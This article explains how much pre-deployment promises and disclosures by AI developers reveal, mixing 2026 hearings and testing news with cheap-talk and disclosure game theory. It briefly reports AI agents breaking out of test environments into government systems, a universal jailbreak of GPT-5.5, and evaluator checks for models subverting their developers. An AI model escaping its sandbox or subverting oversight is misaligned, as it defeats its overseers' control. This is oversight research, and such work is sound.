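# Questioning AI developers and AI systems before deployment: how much their answers reveal about later conduct

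## What questioning before a role or a release can tell you

In October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to promise under oath that their companies would not release an artificial intelligence (AI) model that had failed a safety test. None of the four gave an unequivocal promise, according to Swissinfo's *Empresas de IA defienden su control de seguridad ante el Consejo Municipal*. Her request is an example of pre-deployment questioning, which means asking an AI developer or the AI system itself, before a release, what it will do afterwards.

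Questioning AI developers and AI systems before deployment applies an old practice to a new subject. US senators question Supreme Court nominees about how they would judge, and employers question applicants about how they would work. In each case, a respondent who wants a seat, a job or a release describes their future conduct to someone who must decide before seeing any of it. The respondent usually knows which answer would help their case.

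Questioners need to ask before an appointment or a release because these decisions are hard to reverse. If they could wait a year and watch, they would have little need to ask. A Supreme Court justice can serve for life. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence to a House of Commons committee that some AI models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely.

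### From a trained model to a released one

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a person. Deployment means putting a model to use, usually by releasing it to the public or to paying customers. Developers also deploy models internally, for their own work, and this can begin long before a release. Harm can also begin during testing, which a promise about releases does not cover. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) breaking out of test environments and accessing government systems.

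A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Expert testers needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the model's refusals. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had done so.

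Developers publish two documents around these tests. The first is a frontier safety framework, which states which capabilities will trigger which safeguards, delays or halts. The later one is a system card for a particular model, which describes the evaluations the developer ran, their results, and whether the model reached the capabilities named in the framework.

Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The promise therefore commits each company only to holding back models that it considers unsafe.

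### Who asks, and what they can do about the answer

Legislatures question companies in public. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published before the Commons committee's October 2026 hearing, lists some of its likely questions. They include whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model. Some legislatures can compel attendance. El Diario NY's *Histórica audiencia en Nueva York para examinar el impacto* (2026) reports that most of the companies at the New York hearing confirmed their attendance late, after the city warned them of a subpoena. A hearing can embarrass a company or help lead to a law, but it cannot by itself stop a release.

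A regulator could demand independent verification of developers' safety claims if it had the power. The Commons committee wants the UK to create a regulator with that power, and with the power to delay or prohibit deployment. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration, and finds no equivalent for AI. The US government has meanwhile intervened without settled rules. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while officials approved access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime, though one with no defined standard for what makes a model safe. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not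 published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Government testing institutes can examine a model directly, which a legislator cannot, but their access is limited. Henry de Zoete, the director of the AI Security Institute, told the Commons committee that his institute does not certify models and cannot prevent a release it considers dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) adds that the institute depends on companies handing over their models voluntarily. Politics can limit that access further. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through US review before the British institute tested them. The American counterpart, now called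 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its staff report informally to the White House.

Customers ask too, typically through security questionnaires before they sign a contract. Their sanction is simple: they can decline to buy.

The questioners of the models themselves are the developers and, increasingly, outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at stages of its training). Apollo is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine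 four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not draw such subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An evaluator could ask the model about all four claims, but Apollo will work mainly from tests, training data and monitoring records. A model's own account of its behavior, known as a self-report, is a separate kind of evidence.

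### Revealing and binding

An answer can reveal what the respondent already intends, and it can also commit the respondent to something. Questioners often want both and do not always notice which one they got.

Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told the Commons committee that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", and offered the decision as evidence that the company takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. If the account is right, it reveals something about how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't commit the company to anything when the next model is ready.

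Six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026. At a meeting in December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All six accepted the same terms, so the agreement does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. But it names acts and dates, and it is easier to establish that a company missed a date than that it failed to be "committed to safety". On a review by an independent board committee, the companies only "will aim" to hold a meeting by the January date. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary, so a company that misses a date risks mainly its reputation.

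An oath exposes a witness to punishment for knowingly making a false statement, which can include lying about present intentions, but it does not by itself oblige the witness's employer to keep a promise.

A promise can be well worth getting even if it doesn't help predict which developers will keep it. Suppose that 100 developers all promise to let an outsider test their models before release, and that 50 of them would have done so anyway. Because all 100 gave the same answer, the questioner can't tell which 50 those are. Now suppose that breaking the promise carries a fine, which persuades 20 of the other 50 to comply. The questioner still can't tell the developers apart, but 70 of them allow testing instead of 50.

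### Why a sincere-sounding answer fails

A developer might promise in March that an independent evaluator will test its next model, then release the model in September without that test. At least three different sequences of events could explain this.

The developer may have lied, having already decided to skip the test but said otherwise because the truth would have hurt its interests. Evidence that former employees gave to the Commons committee suggests a motive. They described commercial pressures in the industry, and contracts and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. This does not prove that any particular answer was a lie.

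The developer may also not have known what it would do. The person who answers for a company may not be the person who decides. OpenAI's witness in New York was its head of policy development and operations, and Meta's was a director of AI policy and legislation, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. A company may also not know what its own model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had "saturated" the company's cyber evaluations, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to track further progress. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and it still reported uncertainty about whether the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "High" level of cyber risk for a model released the same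 day. Transformer's *Going in blind* collects these admissions. A company may sincerely promise to hold back any model that passes a certain threshold and still be unable to tell whether a particular model has passed it.

In the remaining case, the developer meant what it said in March, but then something changed. For example, a rival released a stronger model in August, or money ran short. Control over the model can change too. Duff Gordon told the Commons committee that OpenAI could halt the training or deployment of a model that the security services had flagged as dangerous, provided that OpenAI controlled it. Anthropic's representative said that his company would withdraw a model on convincing evidence of danger. Both added that other firms sometimes host their models, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports, so the developers cannot always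 switch a model off themselves. Circumstances can also make a developer look better than its intentions. The White House's request delayed GPT-5.6 regardless of what OpenAI had planned, so the delay is weak evidence of whether an earlier promise of caution was sincere.

The three histories look alike to an outsider in September, but they need different remedies. A penalty may deter lying, but it cannot give a respondent knowledge it lacks, and may only make its answers vaguer. If the respondent doesn't know the answer, the questioner needs better tests or a witness with authority over the decision. If circumstances might change, the questioner can ask about the change in advance, such as what the developer will do if a competitor releases first.

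### How far an answer should move the questioner

An answer is informative if respondents who will keep a commitment (keepers) give it at a different rate from those who will break it (breakers). The likelihood ratio measures this difference as the probability that a keeper gives the answer divided by the probability that a breaker does. A ratio of 1 means the answer is uninformative.

The ratio enters the calculation through Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds the rule is short:

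odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the questioner starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company will keep its word, or odds of 1 to 1, and can ask one of two questions. The easy one is "Will you put safety first?" The demanding one is "Will you let an evaluator whom you did not choose block the release?" Some companies that would keep their word would say no to the demanding question, since agreeing to it has drawbacks even for a company that means well.

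| | Easy question | Demanding question |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers who answer yes | 95% | 60% |
| Breakers who answer yes | 90% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | about 1.06 | 3 |
| Probability of a keeper after a yes | about 51% | 75% |
| Probability of a keeper after any other answer | about 33% | about 33% |

For the easy question, 95 divided by 90 is about 1.06, so the odds move from 1 to about 1.06 and the probability rises from 50% to about 51%. For the demanding question, the odds move from 1 to 3 and the probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the questioner would approve a release only above 70%, no answer to the easy question could change the decision, so there was no point in asking that question to gain information.

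As the bottom row shows, failing to say yes is equally damaging on both questions, because breakers fail to say yes twice as often as keepers on each (10% against 5% on the easy question, and 80% against 40% on the demanding one). But only 7.5% of respondents fail to say yes to the easy question, against 60% for the demanding one, so nearly all the information in the easy question comes from an answer the questioner will rarely hear.

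It would take about twenty easy questions, all answered yes, to give as much evidence as one yes to the demanding question, assuming each answer is independent of the others. Answers that one communications team prepared together are not independent, so it would take more than twenty of them.

The effect of an answer also depends on the starting probability. A yes with a ratio of 3 raises a probability of 10% to 25%, and a probability of 90% to about 96%. Two legislators who agree on how strongly an answer counts as evidence can therefore still disagree about the release, because they started from different probabilities.

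The arithmetic is simple, but finding the real percentages is difficult because it takes a record of what respondents said and what they then did. For AI developers, that record covers a handful of companies over a few years. Sometimes the incentives alone give a fair idea of the ratio. If saying yes has no downside, nobody can check the answer and it binds nobody (game theorists call such statements cheap talk), a breaker who wants the release has as much reason to say yes as a keeper, and the ratio will be close to 1.

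## When a promise carries no information

A questioner can often work out how much a promise will reveal before hearing it, by considering what the respondent would gain from each possible answer. Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse a new model. A careful developer would delay the release if the model failed a late safety test, and a hasty developer would release it anyway. The developer knows which kind it is, but the regulator initially considers both equally likely.

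Careful and hasty developers both want approval, which is worth 1 to them, while a refusal is worth 0. The regulator gains 1 by approving a careful developer, loses 2 by approving a hasty one, and gets 0 if it refuses. It should therefore approve only if the probability that the developer is careful is above two thirds, the point at which the expected gain (2/3 × 1) equals the expected loss (1/3 × 2). Before deciding, the regulator asks the developer whether it would delay after a failed test. The answer is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that giving it does not in itself change either side's payoffs.

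### Why both developers promise

Suppose the regulator believed the promise, approving every developer that made it and refusing the rest. A careful developer would promise, and so would a hasty one, because it would get 1 for promising and 0 for confessing. But if both promise, the likelihood ratio is 1, the probability stays at 50%, and the regulator should refuse.

That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The hasty developer gains nothing by confessing, and the careful developer can't say anything that the hasty one couldn't copy. The regulator has no reason to treat the promise as evidence, since every developer makes it.

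Making a promise longer or more solemn doesn't make it more informative. If some wording made approval more likely, both kinds of developer would use it, so in equilibrium every answer that developers actually give must lead to the same chance of approval. The regulator therefore makes the same decision it would have made without asking. If it had started out 80% confident, instead of 50%, that a developer wouldn't release after a failed test, it would have approved every developer, including the one in five that would. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of notes for a course at MIT, lists standard cases in which talk cannot inform, including that of a speaker who always wants the same decision.

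Job interviews have the same problem. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an applicant who wants the better-paid, more demanding job whether or not she can do it well, so she claims high ability either way. In a similar example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good.

The careful developer also loses, because the regulator would approve it if it could tell the two apart, but at 50% it refuses both. To stand out, the careful developer must do something the hasty one would not copy, such as showing test results it could not have faked or agreeing to a penalty for breaking its promise.

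### When interests partly overlap

The release game is an extreme case, because what the developer wants has nothing to do with whether it is careful. In practice a developer usually wants some precaution, since an accident would hurt it too, though perhaps less precaution than the regulator wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this kind of partial conflict. In their model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.)

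An example shows where the ranges come from. Suppose a model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the risk, but the regulator doesn't, so it sets a level of precaution equal to the risk it expects. The developer wants precaution to be 0.1 lower than the true risk. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level of precaution it wanted and the level set.

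The regulator cannot rely on getting exact reports here. A developer whose model has a risk of 0.6 wants precaution of 0.5, so the developer would report 0.5 if the regulator took reports at face value. If the regulator corrected by adding 0.1 to every report, the developer would report 0.4, and any larger correction would lead to a larger understatement.

Now suppose that the developer can say only "below *x*" or "above *x*". After "below *x*" the regulator expects a risk of *x*/2, and after "above *x*" it expects (1 + *x*)/2. The boundary has to sit where the developer is indifferent between the two messages. If *b* is the gap between the two sides, a developer whose risk is exactly *x* wants precaution of *x* − *b*, and it is indifferent when that level lies halfway between the two on offer:

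*x* − *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = 1/4 + *x*/2

*x* = 1/2 + 2*b*

With a gap of 0.1, the boundary is 0.7. The regulator sets precaution at 0.35 after "below 0.7" and at 0.85 after "above 0.7".

A developer in the higher range admits it because the only lie available would bring much less precaution than it wants. A developer with a risk of 0.8, for example, wants precaution of 0.7. Telling the truth gets it 0.85, which is 0.15 too much, while lying gets it 0.35, which is 0.35 too little. It would like to understate the risk slightly, but it can only claim to be in the lower range. A developer with a risk of 0.6 is in the lower range and wants 0.5. It also tells the truth, because 0.35 is closer to 0.5 than 0.85 is.

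The boundary is above the middle because the developer favours low precaution, which makes "below" the more attractive answer. This has the useful effect of making an admission more precise than a reassurance. "Above 0.7" narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.7 for "below 0.7".

As the gap grows, the boundary moves up, reaching 1 at a gap of 0.25. No developer then says "above", so all give the same answer and the regulator always sets precaution at 0.5. As the gap shrinks, more messages become possible. The indifference condition must hold at every boundary, which makes each range narrower than the one below it by four times the gap. With three ranges, the widths are 1/3 + 4*b*, 1/3 and 1/3 − 4*b*. The top range exists only if the gap is smaller than 1/12, or about 0.083, so a gap of 0.1 allows only two messages.

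| Gap between developer and regulator | Most messages that can survive | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 |

The closer the developer's interests are to the regulator's, the more precise the developer's answers can be, and both sides benefit from that precision. With two messages instead of none, the regulator's average squared error falls from about 0.083 to about 0.031. The developer's average loss falls by the same amount, because the developer also loses when the regulator guesses badly.

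Even when informative answers are possible, the theory does not guarantee them. If the regulator ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if those words are random, the regulator is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every cheap-talk game. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd where people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other, since listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. A regulator that ignored everything companies say would therefore lose information on subjects where their interests are close to its own.

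The model gives questioners a reason not to demand more precision than the respondent has an incentive to provide truthfully. If a developer wants much less precaution than the regulator does, the regulator can make it state a risk to two decimal places but will learn no more from the number than from "low" or "high".

A regulator may also be able to find a question on which its interests and the developer's are closer. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale whatever the quality, so the buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods. But the seller can credibly say which is better, and in their example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a regulator might learn more by asking which of two safeguards works better than by asking whether they work. The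 result is fragile, though, because if one safeguard is cheaper to run, the developer has a reason to recommend it even if it works less well.

Another option is to question two people who both know the truth and, if their answers conflict, make a decision that both would hate, such as an indefinite delay. Neither can then gain by lying alone. Wolitzky cautions that a decision so bad for both may not exist. Even if one does, two colleagues can agree on the same lie beforehand.

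### Promises that are worth keeping

A promise is about what the speaker will do, and the speaker can still change its mind, whereas a statement about risk describes something that already exists. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements of intent. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. They regard a statement that passes both as highly credible.

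A promise can carry information when the speaker has no reason to lie or to break it, as when two colleagues agree where to eat. A closer example for AI would be a developer telling government testers which day it will deliver a model. If the developer wants the tests to go ahead, it gains nothing by naming the wrong day, and once the testers have scheduled staff for that day, it has a reason to deliver on time. The testers learn something they didn't know and can plan around it without a contract.

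A promise to extend testing may fail both criteria. Suppose two rival developers each promise two extra months of testing. The figures below are one developer's payoffs, taken from Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

| | Rival tests for longer | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for longer | 7 | 5 |
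| Developer releases early | 8 | 6 |

The developer's payoff is 1 higher in either column if it releases early, so it has no incentive to keep its promise. Whatever it plans to do, it also wants its rival to believe the promise and test for longer. The promise therefore doesn't help predict what the developer will do, even though both developers would be better off if both kept their word.

Suppose the payoffs change slightly. A developer that tests for longer now gets 9 if its rival does the same, and 0 if the rival releases early. A developer that releases early gets 8 if its rival tests for longer, and 7 if the rival also releases early. A developer that expects its rival to test for longer now wants to do so too (9 beats 8), so the promise is now self-committing. It still isn't self-signalling, because a developer that plans to release early also gains if its rival tests for longer (8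 beats 7). The economist Robert Aumann argued that listeners should not believe such a promise. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

A regulator that hears a promise of longer testing should therefore find out what the developer would gain by keeping it when it falls due, because asking for firmer wording doesn't change the developer's incentives.

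### What people do in experiments

All of this assumes that respondents lie whenever lying benefits them. Many experiments have tested that assumption, and people are more honest than the theory predicts.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game once for real money. Player A could stay out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling always gave B $10, and gave A $12 unless the die came up 1, which left A with nothing. B could keep the $14 without A knowing, because A might get nothing either way and never learned what B had chosen. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. Under the standard assumptions of game theory, the message should make no difference, because a selfish B keeps the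 $14 and A, expecting this, stays out.

Without messages, 44% of the B players chose to roll. With messages from B to A, 67% did, and the proportion of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payment for staying out to $7 each, messages increased rolling from 25% to 49%. In sessions where A, the player at risk, wrote to B instead, 39% of B players rolled, which was not significantly different from the 44% who rolled without messages. Promises from B seem to have increased rolling in a way that appeals from A did not.

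Of the B players who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could send a message but made no promise. Part of that difference may be selection, since people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to say so. Comparing sessions with and without messages gives better evidence that communication changed what people did, because participants did not choose which kind they joined.

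*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove any pressure on the students to behave well because researchers were watching. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this against a simpler explanation, that people dislike breaking their own word. He studied 192 students in Jena, in six groups that each played eight rounds. In each round, paired students exchanged short messages, which usually included promises, before a random draw gave one of them the choice between keeping €14 and rolling a die. In half of the pairs, Vanberg then replaced the other student with someone from another pair. The student with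 the choice knew about the switch and could read what the new partner had been promised. The new partner didn't know about the switch, and so had the same reason to expect a roll as someone whose partner hadn't changed.

Students who had promised rolled 73% of the time for the partner they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, and 52% of the time for a new partner who had received no promise. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, the switch should have made little difference. The students felt bound by their own promise to a particular person, and someone else's promise had no detectable effect on them.

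The counts from the two experiments also show how much an observer would have learned from a promise. In the table, the Santa Barbara column combines both versions of the game in which B could write, and the Jena column covers pairs that Vanberg did not switch.

| | Santa Barbara | Jena |
|---|---|---|
| Rollers who had promised | 38 of 52 (73%) | 227 of 266 (85%) |
| Non-rollers who had promised | 10 of 39 (26%) | 82 of 118 (69%) |
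| Likelihood ratio of a promise | about 2.9 | about 1.2 |

Starting from 50%, a promise would have raised the probability of a roll to about 74% in Santa Barbara but only to about 55% in Jena. Neither ratio is precise. The Santa Barbara ratio comes from 91 people and differs a lot between the two versions of the game (about 1.5 and 5.2), and the Jena ratio counts the same students several times. Promises were probably less informative in Jena because about 80% of students made them, including most of those who then kept the money. A promise that nearly everyone makes can still change behavior, even if it does little to show who will keep it. In separate Jena sessions without any switching, Vanberg found that communication raised rolling from 51% to 74%.

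There is much more evidence on lying about facts. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies, which had more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant privately rolls a die or tosses a coin, reports the result, and earns more for a higher report. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is false, but researchers can compare a whole group's reports with what chance would produce. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This held when the payments were 500 times larger and when participants repeated the task up to 50 times. The method measures how much money people left unclaimed, so it cannot show how many people lied.

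Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. The explanations that fit the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. Participants exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true result, and they lied more when a lie was less conspicuous. When the chance of drawing the better-paid result rose from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. The same may apply to any question that nearly every respondent answers reassuringly, because one more false reassurance won't stand out.

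The release game can account for this honesty by including a lying cost, which is whatever the respondent expects to lose by giving a false answer, whether through conscience, reputation or a penalty. A hasty developer then lies only if it values approval more than it minds the lying cost. Suppose that 60% of hasty developers would rather lose approval than lie. All careful developers promise but only 40% of hasty ones do, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5. The promise raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to about 71%, which is enough for approval. If only 30% of hasty developers were unwilling to lie, the probability would rise to about 59%, and the regulator should still refuse. The value of the promise now depends on how many hasty developers are unwilling to lie, which the regulator cannot work out from the incentives alone.

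### From students to companies

None of these experiments studied companies, and there is reason to expect a company's promise to be weaker than a student's. The students in Santa Barbara gave up $4 by rolling, whereas a release can be worth enormously more to a company. Honesty survived a 500-fold increase in payments, but only in laboratory experiments.

A more basic difference is that a company's spokesperson may not make the later decision. Whoever does is in a similar position to Vanberg's switched students, who knew that someone else had made a promise and behaved as if nobody had. The person who received the promise may have changed too. In Jena, students who had promised one partner were no more likely to roll for a different one than students who had promised nobody, so someone who made a promise to one official may feel little obligation to that official's successor.

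The comparison isn't exact. Vanberg's students were strangers with no common employer, whereas a chief executive who breaks a spokesperson's promise is breaking the company's word, and colleagues may object or resign. Companies also face the same regulators repeatedly, while the students never met the same partner twice. A company that expects to need approval for its next model has a reason to protect its reputation even if nobody there feels guilty. Charness and Dufwenberg suggested, as a direction for research, that guilt might matter between a procurement agency and its contractor, or between the co-owners of a firm.

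Reputation gives a company a reason to keep a promise only if someone can tell when the company breaks it. To outsiders, a company that ignored an internal test result may look like one whose model passed the test, much as player A in the Santa Barbara experiment couldn't tell a selfish partner from an unlucky roll. Keeping the promise would then depend more on conscience, the motive that seems least likely to pass from one person to another.

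A questioner can at least ask who will decide whether to release the model, and ask that person to make the promise. Vanberg's results give some reason to think people are more likely to keep a promise they made themselves, though that advantage may disappear if the person leaves or loses authority before the release.

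## How to read refusals and missing evidence

A hasty developer can copy a careful developer's promise without having the test results to support it. Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that the respondent could have withheld but not faked, such as evaluation logs, outside testers' reports or signed contracts. When such evidence exists, silence can be informative too, because a developer with a good result would normally want to show it.

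Some factual claims can't be verified. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. An evaluator with access to the model and the test could likewise check a developer's claim that the model refused 97% of the dangerous requests in that test, but nobody could check a claim that the model is "safe" without first agreeing on what the word means.

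### Why silence can identify the worst result

Suppose an independent laboratory gives every new model a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and sends the score only to the developer. The developer can publish the score or say nothing, but cannot change it. The regulator wants to estimate the score accurately, and the developer wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

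If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would estimate each one's score at 3, the average. A developer with a 5 would do better by publishing. But if all the developers with a 5 publish, the silent ones must have scores of 1 to 4, which average 2.5. A developer with a 4 then has a clear reason to publish too, and the same reasoning applies next to developers with a 3, and then to those with a 2.

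| Scores of the developers still silent | Regulator's estimate after silence | Best silent developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | publishes its 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | publishes its 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | publishes its 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | publishes its 2 |
| 1 | 1 | gains nothing by publishing |

Economists call this unravelling. The regulator ends up knowing every score, even those that developers would have preferred to hide. The steps need not happen one after another, since each developer can work through them before deciding whether to disclose. The result also doesn't depend on there being five scores, because in any silent group with different scores, the best member is above the group's average and so gains by disclosing its score.

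Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. Grossman showed that this reasoning holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so it doesn't depend on competition or the seller's reputation. A regulator can read vague answers the same way. If a developer reports that its model scored "above 60%", the regulator should assume the score was barely above 60%.

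Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". He also suggested that a similar game could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

The argument assumes that nobody can fake the evidence, that disclosure is free, that the questioner knows the evidence exists, and that the questioner takes silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. When people question AI developers, at least one of the last three assumptions is often false.

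### When the test may not have been run

A developer that publishes no result may have a bad one or none at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. His explanation was that shareholders can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

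The same model can describe a safety test. Suppose the score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer has a result with probability *q*. A developer without a result can't prove it has none. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is above a threshold *T* and otherwise stays silent.

Silence can therefore come from a developer with no result, whose model would score 0.5 on average, or from a developer hiding a score below *T*, which would be *T*/2 on average. The regulator's estimate after silence weights these two averages by how often each case occurs. At the threshold, the developer must be indifferent between publishing *T* and being taken for a typical silent developer, so *T* must equal that estimate. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, gives the condition for any distribution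 of scores. For evenly spread scores it becomes:

*T* = [(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *q* × *T* × *T*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *T*]

The bottom of the fraction is the probability of silence, made up of the developers with no result and those with a result below *T*. Solving for *T* gives:

*T* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *q*)]

The threshold is about 0.41 when the probability that the developer has a result is 0.5, and it falls to about 0.24 when that probability is 0.9.

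| Probability that the developer has a result | It hides scores below | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In the top row, a developer whose model scored 0.05 can stay silent, and the regulator will treat the model as if it had scored 0.41, because most silent developers have no result to report. As developers become more likely to have a result, fewer stay silent, and the regulator assumes a lower score for those that do.

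A questioner should therefore find out whether the developer ran the test before asking how the model did. If the regulator knows a result exists, the original argument applies again, and a silent developer can expect the worst estimate. If it knows no result exists, it can keep its starting estimate of 0.5 and ask for the test to be run.

Asking "Did you run the test?" may not be enough, because a developer with a bad score has a reason to say no. A developer can prove that it ran a test by showing the result, but it usually can't prove that it didn't run one. The questioner may need to ask someone else, such as the outside evaluator who would have done the work. It can also ask the developer in advance which tests it will run and when, before the developer knows which results it will want to hide. If one of those results is missing after the test was due, the questioner has good reason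 to think that the result exists.

Dye's model treats having a result as a matter of chance, but a developer can decide whether to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will avoid testing only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a disclosure rule, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so the seller might as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, buyers can take silence as a sign that the seller has none, so the seller can safely avoid testing. A regulator that requires developers to publish their test results should therefore also require them to run the tests.

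### Choosing which results to show

Developers usually run many tests, and a legislator or customer can't read every result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts about a product. In the equilibrium he described, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported.

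Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reports the best three. On average those three will be about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73. Their average is 0.82, although the average across all ten tests is 0.5. A regulator that knows there were ten tests can correct for this, since the seven unreported scores are below 0.73 and should average about 0.36. But if the regulator thinks there were only three tests, it has no reason to correct the average.

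Milgrom pointed out that his main result assumes a lot about the buyer, who must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each fact reported. A questioner should ask how many tests the developer ran, how many times it ran each one, and which versions of the model it tested. Otherwise, the developer could run the same test on five versions and report only the best score.

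### When disclosure is costly

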